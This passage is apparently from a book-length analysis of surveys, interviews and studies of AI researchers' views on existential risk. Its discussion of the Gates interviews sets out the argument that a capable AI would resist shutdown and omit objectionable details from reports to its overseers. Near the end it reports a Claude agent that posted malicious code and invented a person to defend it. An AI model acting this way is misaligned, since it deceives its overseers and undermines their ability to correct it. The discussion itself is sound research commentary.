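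The research is broad, but the search method affected the share of papers on each topic. "Robust" is an ordinary statistical term for methods that cope with bad data, so searching for it finds many papers on that subject. The study also left out most preprints, along with online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged these omissions.

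Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched the same two databases for papers about existential risk. They narrowed 233 results to 81 papers, in which they found bold claims with little support and frequent comparisons of machines with people. One paper claimed that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Much of this criticism seems deserved, but it does not apply to the technical argument, which does not depend on AI being aware of anything. Because they kept only papers mainly about existential risk, they would have excluded a paper like *Concrete Problems*, which deliberately has a different subject.

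Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in AI safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. They narrowed these to 6,442, or about 6 per cent, using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model that checked relevance. Of these papers, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Among authors with at least two of the papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, which Roytburg and Miller regard as proof of a schism.

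There probably is a divide, but this figure exaggerates it. By the researchers' own count, 51 per cent of the repeat authors had used both safety and ethics keywords, 27 per cent only safety keywords and 22 per cent only ethics keywords. Co-authors also share their paper's keywords, so an author with only safety keywords cannot have a co-author with only ethics keywords, and every link between the camps has to involve someone who has used both.

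The mixed half of the authors seem to have been assigned to one camp or the other. In the published figures, 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' stayed in their own camp. For every link between the camps, that means about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics. If every author belongs to one of the two camps, the in-camp share for everyone is 4.91/5.91, or 83.1 per cent, which matches the published figure. Shared keywords also make collaborators look alike, which raises that share further.

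Roytburg and Miller also reported that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the camps, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as in other sciences. Their finding that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are linked by five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, is better evidence of a divide. The gap is noticeable, but the camps are far from completely separate, and the measure leaves out people who read and cite each other without writing together.

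These counts cannot show why a researcher chose a topic. *Concrete Problems* would be counted as a paper on reward hacking and safe exploration that treats extreme scenarios as unnecessary. Yet a grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Paul Christiano's work on it, and ten years later Christiano was warning of an AI takeover. Dario Amodei, the first author, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

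## Surveys of researchers

Most machine-learning researchers have never signed a letter about extinction or published a paper on it, so surveys are the main evidence of what they think. Both sides of the dispute quote the results, usually as a single percentage, and the percentages can look contradictory. In one large survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5 per cent. In another, 3.4 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both results can be true because the organisers asked very different questions.

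### Etzioni's poll and its headline

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, how soon superintelligence would follow and what risks it would bring. The experts expected the step to superintelligence to take less than 30 years. Müller and Bostrom published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Nick Bostrom had earlier cited surveys of this kind in *Superintelligence*.

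Oren Etzioni disliked the news coverage the book had inspired and thought it leaned too heavily on such surveys, so he organised his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when people would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent thought it would never happen.

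That September, MIT Technology Review ran Etzioni's article on the results under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, but he did think superintelligent AI was a threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about dates. He had then called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated everyone who gave a later date as unworried. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

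They were right about the headline, but the poll was still decent evidence that few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon. Its response rate of 41 per cent was far higher than those of the larger surveys that followed.

Dafoe and Russell cited Bostrom's finding that more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Because this figure combines the two outcomes, it does not show how many researchers feared existential catastrophe. Etzioni replied in November, apologising for having quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data.

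### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run nearly the same survey several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. These respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, as had the 738 who answered in 2022. In October 2023, the organisers extended the survey to researchers who had published in four more leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 people answered.

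For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 did not work. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. After a trial showed that payment increased the response rate, they offered everyone $50. Of the people with working addresses, 15 per cent responded, slightly below the 17 per cent in the 2022 survey. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to only a random part of the sample.

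Every respondent had to assume that unaided machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent received one of three more direct questions about extinction.

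| What the 2023 respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, if it exists, turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |

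The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains, a median of 5 per cent does not mean that 5 per cent of researchers expect disaster. It also does not show how widely the answers vary. On the question about AI advances in general, a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

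The narrowest question had the highest median, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. People tend to answer in round numbers, however, and a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent as soon as more than half of a group answers 10 or above. Here, 51 per cent did so on the narrowest question and 47 per cent on the broader one. With groups of this size, that gap could be chance, although the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent is therefore a poor basis for an argument.

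News stories tended to report the range of answers as a single finding. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* began with a 5 per cent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But the median answer to the question about control was 10 per cent, and all three direct questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

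Most respondents were hopeful but unsure. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, and many of them were also among the 68 per cent, so neither figure alone shows whether the field is optimistic or frightened.

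Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50 per cent or more rose from 3 to 9 per cent. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction, the mean estimate was 9 per cent, down from 14 the year before. The share who put the chance at 10 per cent or more had fallen from 48 to 38 per cent. The 2023 sample included more conferences, but people from the original two answered much like the rest. At least by that autumn, the growing alarm among the field's most famous researchers had apparently not spread to their colleagues.

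The respondents also disagreed about what to do. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose slower than the current speed and 39 per cent chose faster. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower", the answer closest to the pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for in March. Many more, about 70 per cent, wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. The organisers' definition of such research included making models easier to understand, so this result does not show support for work on extinction in particular.

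Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable machine will do what people literally ask for, even if they meant something else. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Andrew Ng had made a similar point when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

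In 2023, 55 per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, which helps explain why so many researchers find the public debate irritating. A researcher can hold this view and still think the danger is real, if they believe the public is worried about the wrong thing.

### Who answered, and who declined

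Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had written about AI risks with Eric Horvitz in 2015, declined an invitation to take the survey in 2023 after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that the organisers had written many of the questions "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that they assumed high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts, and thought that under this assumption almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that respondents were doing careful risk analysis, since nobody asked them to justify their numbers.

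The objection about the assumption applies to the question that everyone received, but not to the three direct questions, which a researcher who thought such machines impossible could have answered with zero. The medians for the direct questions were no lower, so the assumption does not seem to have produced the 5 per cent. It may have influenced the answers indirectly, because respondents had already given a number for extinction when they reached the direct questions. Dietterich's complaint about careful analysis is harder to answer. Respondents spent a median of about 16 minutes on the whole survey, and a few of those minutes are too little time to assess the risk of extinction carefully.

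Other researchers described different problems to Scientific American. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the organisers had asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, had ignored the invitation, as she usually does with emailed requests for work from strangers. She guessed that the survey would under-represent busy senior people, and noted that the organisers had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences.

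Mitchell was right that senior researchers responded less often. Those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as the people invited overall. This seems to have had little effect on the results. Of the highly cited respondents, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, the figure was 48 per cent. Nobody can make the same check for ethics researchers who published only at conferences the survey left out.

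The critics also pointed out that organisations connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, have helped to fund AI Impacts. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. The funding is a fair reason to look closely at the survey questions, and the organisers have published them with the anonymised answers.

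The more serious worry is non-response bias. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader signing as lilly suspected that unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She noted that 95 per cent of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few respondents could have quit in disgust when extinction came up. About 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich had. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction appears only on the third.

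Her best evidence comes from respondents who had barely considered the subject. The organisers asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some chose "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", or "a little", which meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. This group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 per cent, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI. Only about 10 per cent of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

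This is strong evidence against the suspicion that worried people flooded the survey. It is weaker evidence against the opposite bias, in which people who have thought about the subject and dismissed it stay away, because those people would not be in the group that had barely considered it. It also casts doubt on the estimates, since someone who cannot remember thinking about a question is probably making a quick guess. People who had thought about it a lot gave a higher median of 9 per cent, but that does not show which group is more accurate, because worry may have led them to think about it.

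The response rate was 15 per cent, and 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If fewer than about 49 per cent of non-respondents would have done the same, the true median would be below 5 per cent, so a modest response bias could change that result. But for fewer than a quarter of the field to see a risk that high, the share among non-respondents would have to be below about 19 per cent, and such a large difference between the two groups seems unlikely. The survey is therefore better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than that the median researcher puts it at exactly 5 per cent.

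Grace conceded that it is unclear how much of the estimate is for literal extinction and how much for permanent disempowerment or another disaster, and that some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction. A separate forecasting project in 2022, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked only about extinction by 2100. The median among its AI experts was 3 per cent, but with so few experts the uncertainty ranged from about 0.5 to 10 per cent. Experienced forecasters with no special knowledge of AI gave 0.38 per cent.

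The same project found a large framing effect among members of the public with college degrees. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the organisers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. She points out that someone who means 0.0001 per cent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, but nobody appears to have tested this wording on a large sample of machine-learning researchers, which would be cheap and useful.

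### A forecast that researchers got wrong

The AI Impacts surveys also contain forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and these are easier to check. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a task, for example a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s probability that AI can do the task by year *t*, the combined forecast of *N* people is the average

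*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]/*N*, with *n* = *N*,

and the year in the headlines is the one in which *F*(*t*) reaches one half. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, observes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Suppose one person is certain that a task will become feasible in 2030 and another is certain of 2100. Their average is exactly one half for all the years between, and no single date represents either of them.

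The wording of the questions affected the answers even more. In 2023 the combined forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But when the organisers asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although the two events should be close together because an occupation is made up of tasks. The form of the question about tasks also affected the answers. People asked to give the year for a set probability forecast even odds in 17 years, while people asked to give the probability for a set year forecast them in 34.

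The organisers of the 2023 survey asked when AI, given a list of famous open questions in mathematics such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". In the preprint of the results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a forecast of even odds by about 2050, 27 years away. AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026, three years after the survey.

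The forecast was for a system that needs only the list from people, so whether the proof fully meets it depends on how much mathematicians helped. Even a proof with a good deal of human guidance is hard to reconcile with an expected wait of 27 years. The respondents had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could routinely prove theorems fit for leading journals.

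Researchers do not always underestimate the pace of progress. For 15 of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 2023 respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had. The bad forecast about mathematics does show that the 2023 respondents expected slower progress than has since occurred in at least one important area, and some of them would probably give different answers today. It does not show that the estimates of extinction risk were too low, because a system that proves theorems need not be hard to control.

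### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London objected to AI Impacts asking researchers for the probability of extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argued that this question treats researchers as prophets and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They wanted to know which concerns researchers would raise unprompted.

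O'Donovan and colleagues in London identified 165,226 people with AI papers on the preprint site arXiv and invited a random 99,516 of them to take a survey. It was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, with two reminders and no payment. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts all 7,595 people who started. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 answers, or 4.3 per cent of the people invited. The closest comparison with AI Impacts is completed surveys as a share of everyone contacted, which is about 5 per cent for the London survey and 13 per cent for the AI Impacts survey of 2023. The London sample is larger but probably more open to non-response bias, and the team accepts that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

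One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers read 3,718 replies and sorted them into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and lost jobs (7.1 per cent). More people named hype (5.1 per cent) than existential risk (3.4 per cent, or roughly 126 people). One respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and feared what armed forces and profit-hungry corporations would do with much less intelligent systems.

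The 3.4 per cent figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. A reply could receive up to three codes, so the shares add up to about 137 per cent. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0), unspecified "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0). One person in the last category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grew more capable. In the AI Impacts survey, an outcome of that kind could count together with extinction. Adding these four categories to the 3.4 per cent would give 12 per cent if no reply fell into more than one of the five. That is certainly too high as a measure of existential fear, since some of these people were worried about ordinary errors in important decisions. Somewhat more than 3.4 per cent were probably most concerned about loss of control or something worse, but they were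 still a small minority.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, rather than a potential superintelligence. The first part has support, since about a quarter of replies mentioned how people use or misuse AI. The second is doubtful, because 51 per cent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed, although the team let them define the term for themselves. Only 1 per cent of those who disagreed worried about existential risk or alignment. The figure was higher among those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, but still only 5 per cent, so most of that group evidently had other main concerns.

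Researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. In London's worldwide sample, 87 per cent of researchers thought the benefits matched or outweighed the risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the public by Britain's Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1 per cent of researchers, did not believe AI could have a positive impact on people's lives.

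The two groups differed much less about harms. When they chose from similar lists of negative impacts, both put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime in the top three. The public's next choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The similar lists make this comparison more useful than the free-text answers for judging whether the groups disagree. It is still rough because the researchers lived in 92 countries and answered a year after the public, although the team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere.

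Such comparisons can mislead when one group answers "don't know" more often than another. In response to a question about training data, 47 per cent of university researchers and 43 per cent of industry researchers said that AI companies should need explicit permission from the creators of text and images, compared with 37 per cent of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 per cent of researchers. Excluding those answers, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

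### How 5 per cent and 3.4 per cent can both be true

Two surveys can both be accurate if one finds that researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 5 per cent and the other finds that only 3 per cent of researchers name extinction as their greatest worry. For example, 97 out of 100 researchers might put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent but worry most about fraud, because they think criminals are almost certain to use AI for it. The other three might put the chance at 60 per cent and name extinction. If those three instead agreed with the rest, the median would still be 5 per cent, but the share naming extinction would be zero.

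The AI Impacts median is the middle respondent's answer, and it cannot show that researchers in general are very worried about existential risk. The London survey's figure is the share of researchers who ranked that risk as their greatest concern. This share would be the same whether everyone else ranked the risk second or never took it seriously, so the survey cannot show that 96.6 per cent of researchers dismiss it.

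The 2023 AI Impacts survey contains the same pattern, so the difference between the samples is not needed to explain the results. Its organisers also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86 per cent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For manipulation of public opinion, the figure was 79 per cent. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked only seventh by extreme concern. The same pool of respondents gave medians of 5 and 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment.

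Someone who ranked harms by likelihood multiplied by size would put a 5 per cent chance of extinction far above fraud or fake videos, but most researchers do not seem to worry in that way. Some may think the danger is too distant to trouble them, or that they can do nothing about it. For others, 5 per cent may be a way of saying "I can't rule it out" when the survey accepts only numbers. The survey answers are not enough to tell these explanations apart, which is a good reason to talk to researchers at length. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many of the AI experts in a smaller survey had little familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety.

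### Other surveys, and the missing years

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts from a smaller survey of 296 researchers in 2019, some of whom had also answered the AI Impacts survey of 2016. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, according to Grace and colleagues. The AI Impacts surveys before and after it used much the same question, and both had medians of 5 per cent. The difference is another reason to treat the 5 per cent as approximate.

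In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of human language by computer. Of the 327 respondents, 36 per cent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only about 5 per cent of the target population took part, so bias is a concern here too. "Plausible" is also a weak word, and someone who gives the event a 1 per cent chance might agree or disagree. Nor did agreeing require a belief in superintelligence, since a government could cause such a catastrophe by letting a faulty program launch its missiles.

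Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess their peers' views, which can reveal whether researchers misjudge opinion in their own field. AI Impacts asked a simpler question in 2023, about how far respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. About 44 per cent said "not much" and only 10 per cent said "a lot". Since the forecasts ranged over many decades, a fair number of respondents probably overestimated how close they were to the consensus, or wrongly believed that one existed.

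An AAAI panel published another survey in 2025, with 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. A person can hold this view and still agree with the 51 per cent in London who called such intelligence inevitable, if they expect it to come from a different method, as Yann LeCun does. The panel also found that 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly. Neither figure measures how dangerous the respondents thought such a system would be. Pew has also surveyed AI experts, as have Bao and colleagues, mainly to compare them with the public.

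AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and has since published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Going by the title, expectations about timing had evidently moved earlier again. The announcement calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

No comparable survey with fieldwork in 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. The best evidence on ordinary researchers' opinions therefore comes from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do a day's programming and before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts extinction question and still had to compare their answers with those 1,321 researchers had given three years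 earlier.

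## Interviews and first-hand accounts: why researchers disagree

A survey answer of "5 per cent" may reflect a careful argument or a guess. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each to hear their reasons. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers 11 of the conversations, Gates reported emailing strangers and paying participants. PhD students were the largest group, and the median age was about 30. The sample therefore represents ordinary researchers much better than Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun does, although people who ignored the email may have had different views.

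### What 97 researchers told Gates

Gates asked each person to imagine an AI that runs a company and is told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Gates then put two arguments to them. The "alignment" argument is that people cannot yet translate everything they value into a formula, so a highly intelligent system will pursue something slightly different from what its designers meant, which is dangerous. The "instrumental incentives" argument is that such a system will also have a reason to avoid being shut off, even if nobody gives it a survival instinct. For example, if the AI needs human approval for its plans and people want only a one-page memo, it might leave out whatever would make them object.

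Of the 97 researchers, 55 accepted the alignment argument at some point in the conversation, and 58 rejected it at some point. Only 95 gave any opinion, so at least 18 did both. By the same reasoning, at least 15 both accepted and rejected the argument about shutdown. Many researchers were apparently working out their opinion as they talked, which a single answer on a questionnaire would hide. However, the counts are rough, because one person sorted most of the transcripts into categories and Gates did not check all of that work.

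People who rejected the alignment argument often expected engineers to solve the problem as part of normal AI development, or to catch faults in testing before release. Others pointed out that humans have badly aligned goals too, or thought that a system could be safe without perfect alignment. The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers would not write such an objective and that people, or other AI systems, would supervise the machine. Seventeen people volunteered that misuse worried them more. These are mostly engineers' objections, and nearly all of them assume that people will notice problems in time, though few assume that AI will stay weak.

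About three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Some who did not want to work on the subject said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Few such examples existed in early 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

The conversations seem to have influenced some interviewees. Gates asked 58 of them whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said yes. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 interviewees and 82 replied, of whom 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15 per cent a new action at work. Gates noted in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that none of the people who took a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. These figures probably overstate how persuasive the interviews were. Gates tended not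 to ask frustrated people whether they had changed their mind, and a "lasting effect" did not have to mean greater worry. There was no comparison group that had spent an hour discussing something else.

### A community with its own forums and funders

Most of the arguments Gates presented came from a community that had developed largely outside machine learning. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call it an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models to reduce the danger, and keeps up with safety papers on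 the community's forums.

Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave large sums to people and organisations concerned with the far future. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt later that year, but the community survived. Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims, because its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence the public debate.

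This is a good explanation of how the ideas spread, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. Machine learning as a whole also has its own conferences, funders and habits of thought, and most of its money comes from companies that want to build AI. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, published by Tech Policy Press, the editors of the journal issue that carried the paper argue that a small group of wealthy industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. Any doubt that funding casts on researchers who are worried about AI therefore applies at least as much to those who are not.

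Because the AI safety community was so separate, other researchers seldom came across its work, and a sceptic who wanted to read the best case for worry would have had trouble finding it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes "its own parallel universe for knowledge creation", where young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the community. Part of the reason, explained Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, is that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted because many of their opinions "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations".

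### Krueger's memoir

David Krueger, the machine-learning researcher who objected to calling AI catastrophes "accidents", belonged to both groups. In 2026 he published a memoir in instalments, *Diary of a Doomer*. It begins when he gives up on a career in music and chooses Hinton's neural networks course from about a dozen unrelated classes, without knowing who Hinton was.

Krueger recalls that deep-learning researchers around him dismissed Stuart Russell when Russell began to warn about AI. They saw him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach that did not rely on learning from data. His textbook did not make him an authority to people who thought its methods were out of date. This helps explain why it mattered so much when Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed sides in 2023.

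By about 2016, according to Krueger, open mockery had mostly given way to politeness. Strangers at conferences would ask what he worked on, and he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool and start describing their own research. He felt people were humouring him, as they might a member of a cult. He credits the change partly to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and to the first workshop on the subject at a major machine-learning conference. Colleagues now regarded safety as a legitimate speciality, like computer vision, so they could leave it to the specialists.

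His account is valuable for scenes like this, but it comes from a committed participant. Krueger now works full-time on Evitable, an advocacy project, and says he tries to write his daily blog posts in an hour or two. Some of his memories are more than ten years old. He also guesses at people's motives. He suggests, for instance, that the pioneers of deep learning did not want to hear about dangers just as their methods had started to work. That may be right, but the stranger at the conference could have thought the danger improbable, or never have thought about it.

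Four reasons for not worrying come up repeatedly in these accounts and in the public dispute.

### "It is too far off"

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is the best-known version of this argument. LeCun has made a better one, which does not depend on a date. He argues that engineers make particular designs safe, so they cannot do this work before a design exists. In a 2019 debate on Facebook, he said that until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine of any real intelligence, researchers were arguing about the sex of angels.

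Many of Gates's interviewees also thought such machines were far off. Three-quarters expected that AI would eventually be able to do every human job, but only about a third of them said this might happen within 50 years. Another 22 per cent expected it never to happen, most often because they could not see how current methods would lead to it.

Russell replied to LeCun that some problems can be seen before a machine has been designed. A machine built to pursue the wrong fixed objective will do more damage as it gets better at achieving that objective, however it works internally. This argument justifies starting work on such problems early, but it gives engineers little to build.

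In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, describes how the argument that AI's dangers are distant can mislead. He represented Google at a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but he now says he was "right for the wrong reasons". The model was too incompetent to hurt anyone, and he had treated that as an answer to people who were worried about its successors.

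Events have weakened this reason more than the other three. In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that would find new strategies in the real world. Companies now sell agents that pursue a goal for hours. Safety researchers can now run experiments on real systems, so Ng's complaint that there was nothing useful to do no longer holds. A machine that could overpower humanity may still be a long way off, particularly if open-ended work stays as difficult for AI as Sayash Kapoor and colleagues think. But anyone who says in 2026 that such a machine is centuries away has to explain why, which was hardly necessary in 2015.

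### "It distracts from present harms"

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors are the leading advocates of the view that focusing on a hypothetical catastrophe takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and lets the companies responsible escape blame. One researcher in a later survey named the most pressing risk as "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) recommends identifying the camps by their vocabulary, since one talks about safety, another about ethics, and others about security or economics.

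This is an argument about priorities, so the likelihood of catastrophe does not settle it. The best reply is therefore that people do not have to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. The same companies, products and weak oversight produce both, and a rule that forces a company to test its systems could reduce both. In the talk *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) asked researchers who build these models to weigh present harms and future risks together when deciding whether the technology was worth having.

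The evidence on competition between the two causes is mixed. Much of the money that Ahmed and colleagues describe came from donors committed to the far future, who would probably not have spent it on addressing biased software. Political attention is a better example for Gebru's side, because Ahmed and colleagues report that policy-makers in Europe and America turned to the safety community for solutions. Experimenters have tested whether warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms.

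AI agents have since blurred the distinction. When a Claude agent in a British government test posted malicious code and invented a person to defend it, the incident was both an ordinary security problem and a case of a system deceiving the people around it. Other harms remain quite separate. Better control of agents will not get artists paid for their work or improve conditions for the people who filter disturbing material for AI companies. The argument is still strong where these harms are at stake.

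### "It is hype that serves the companies"

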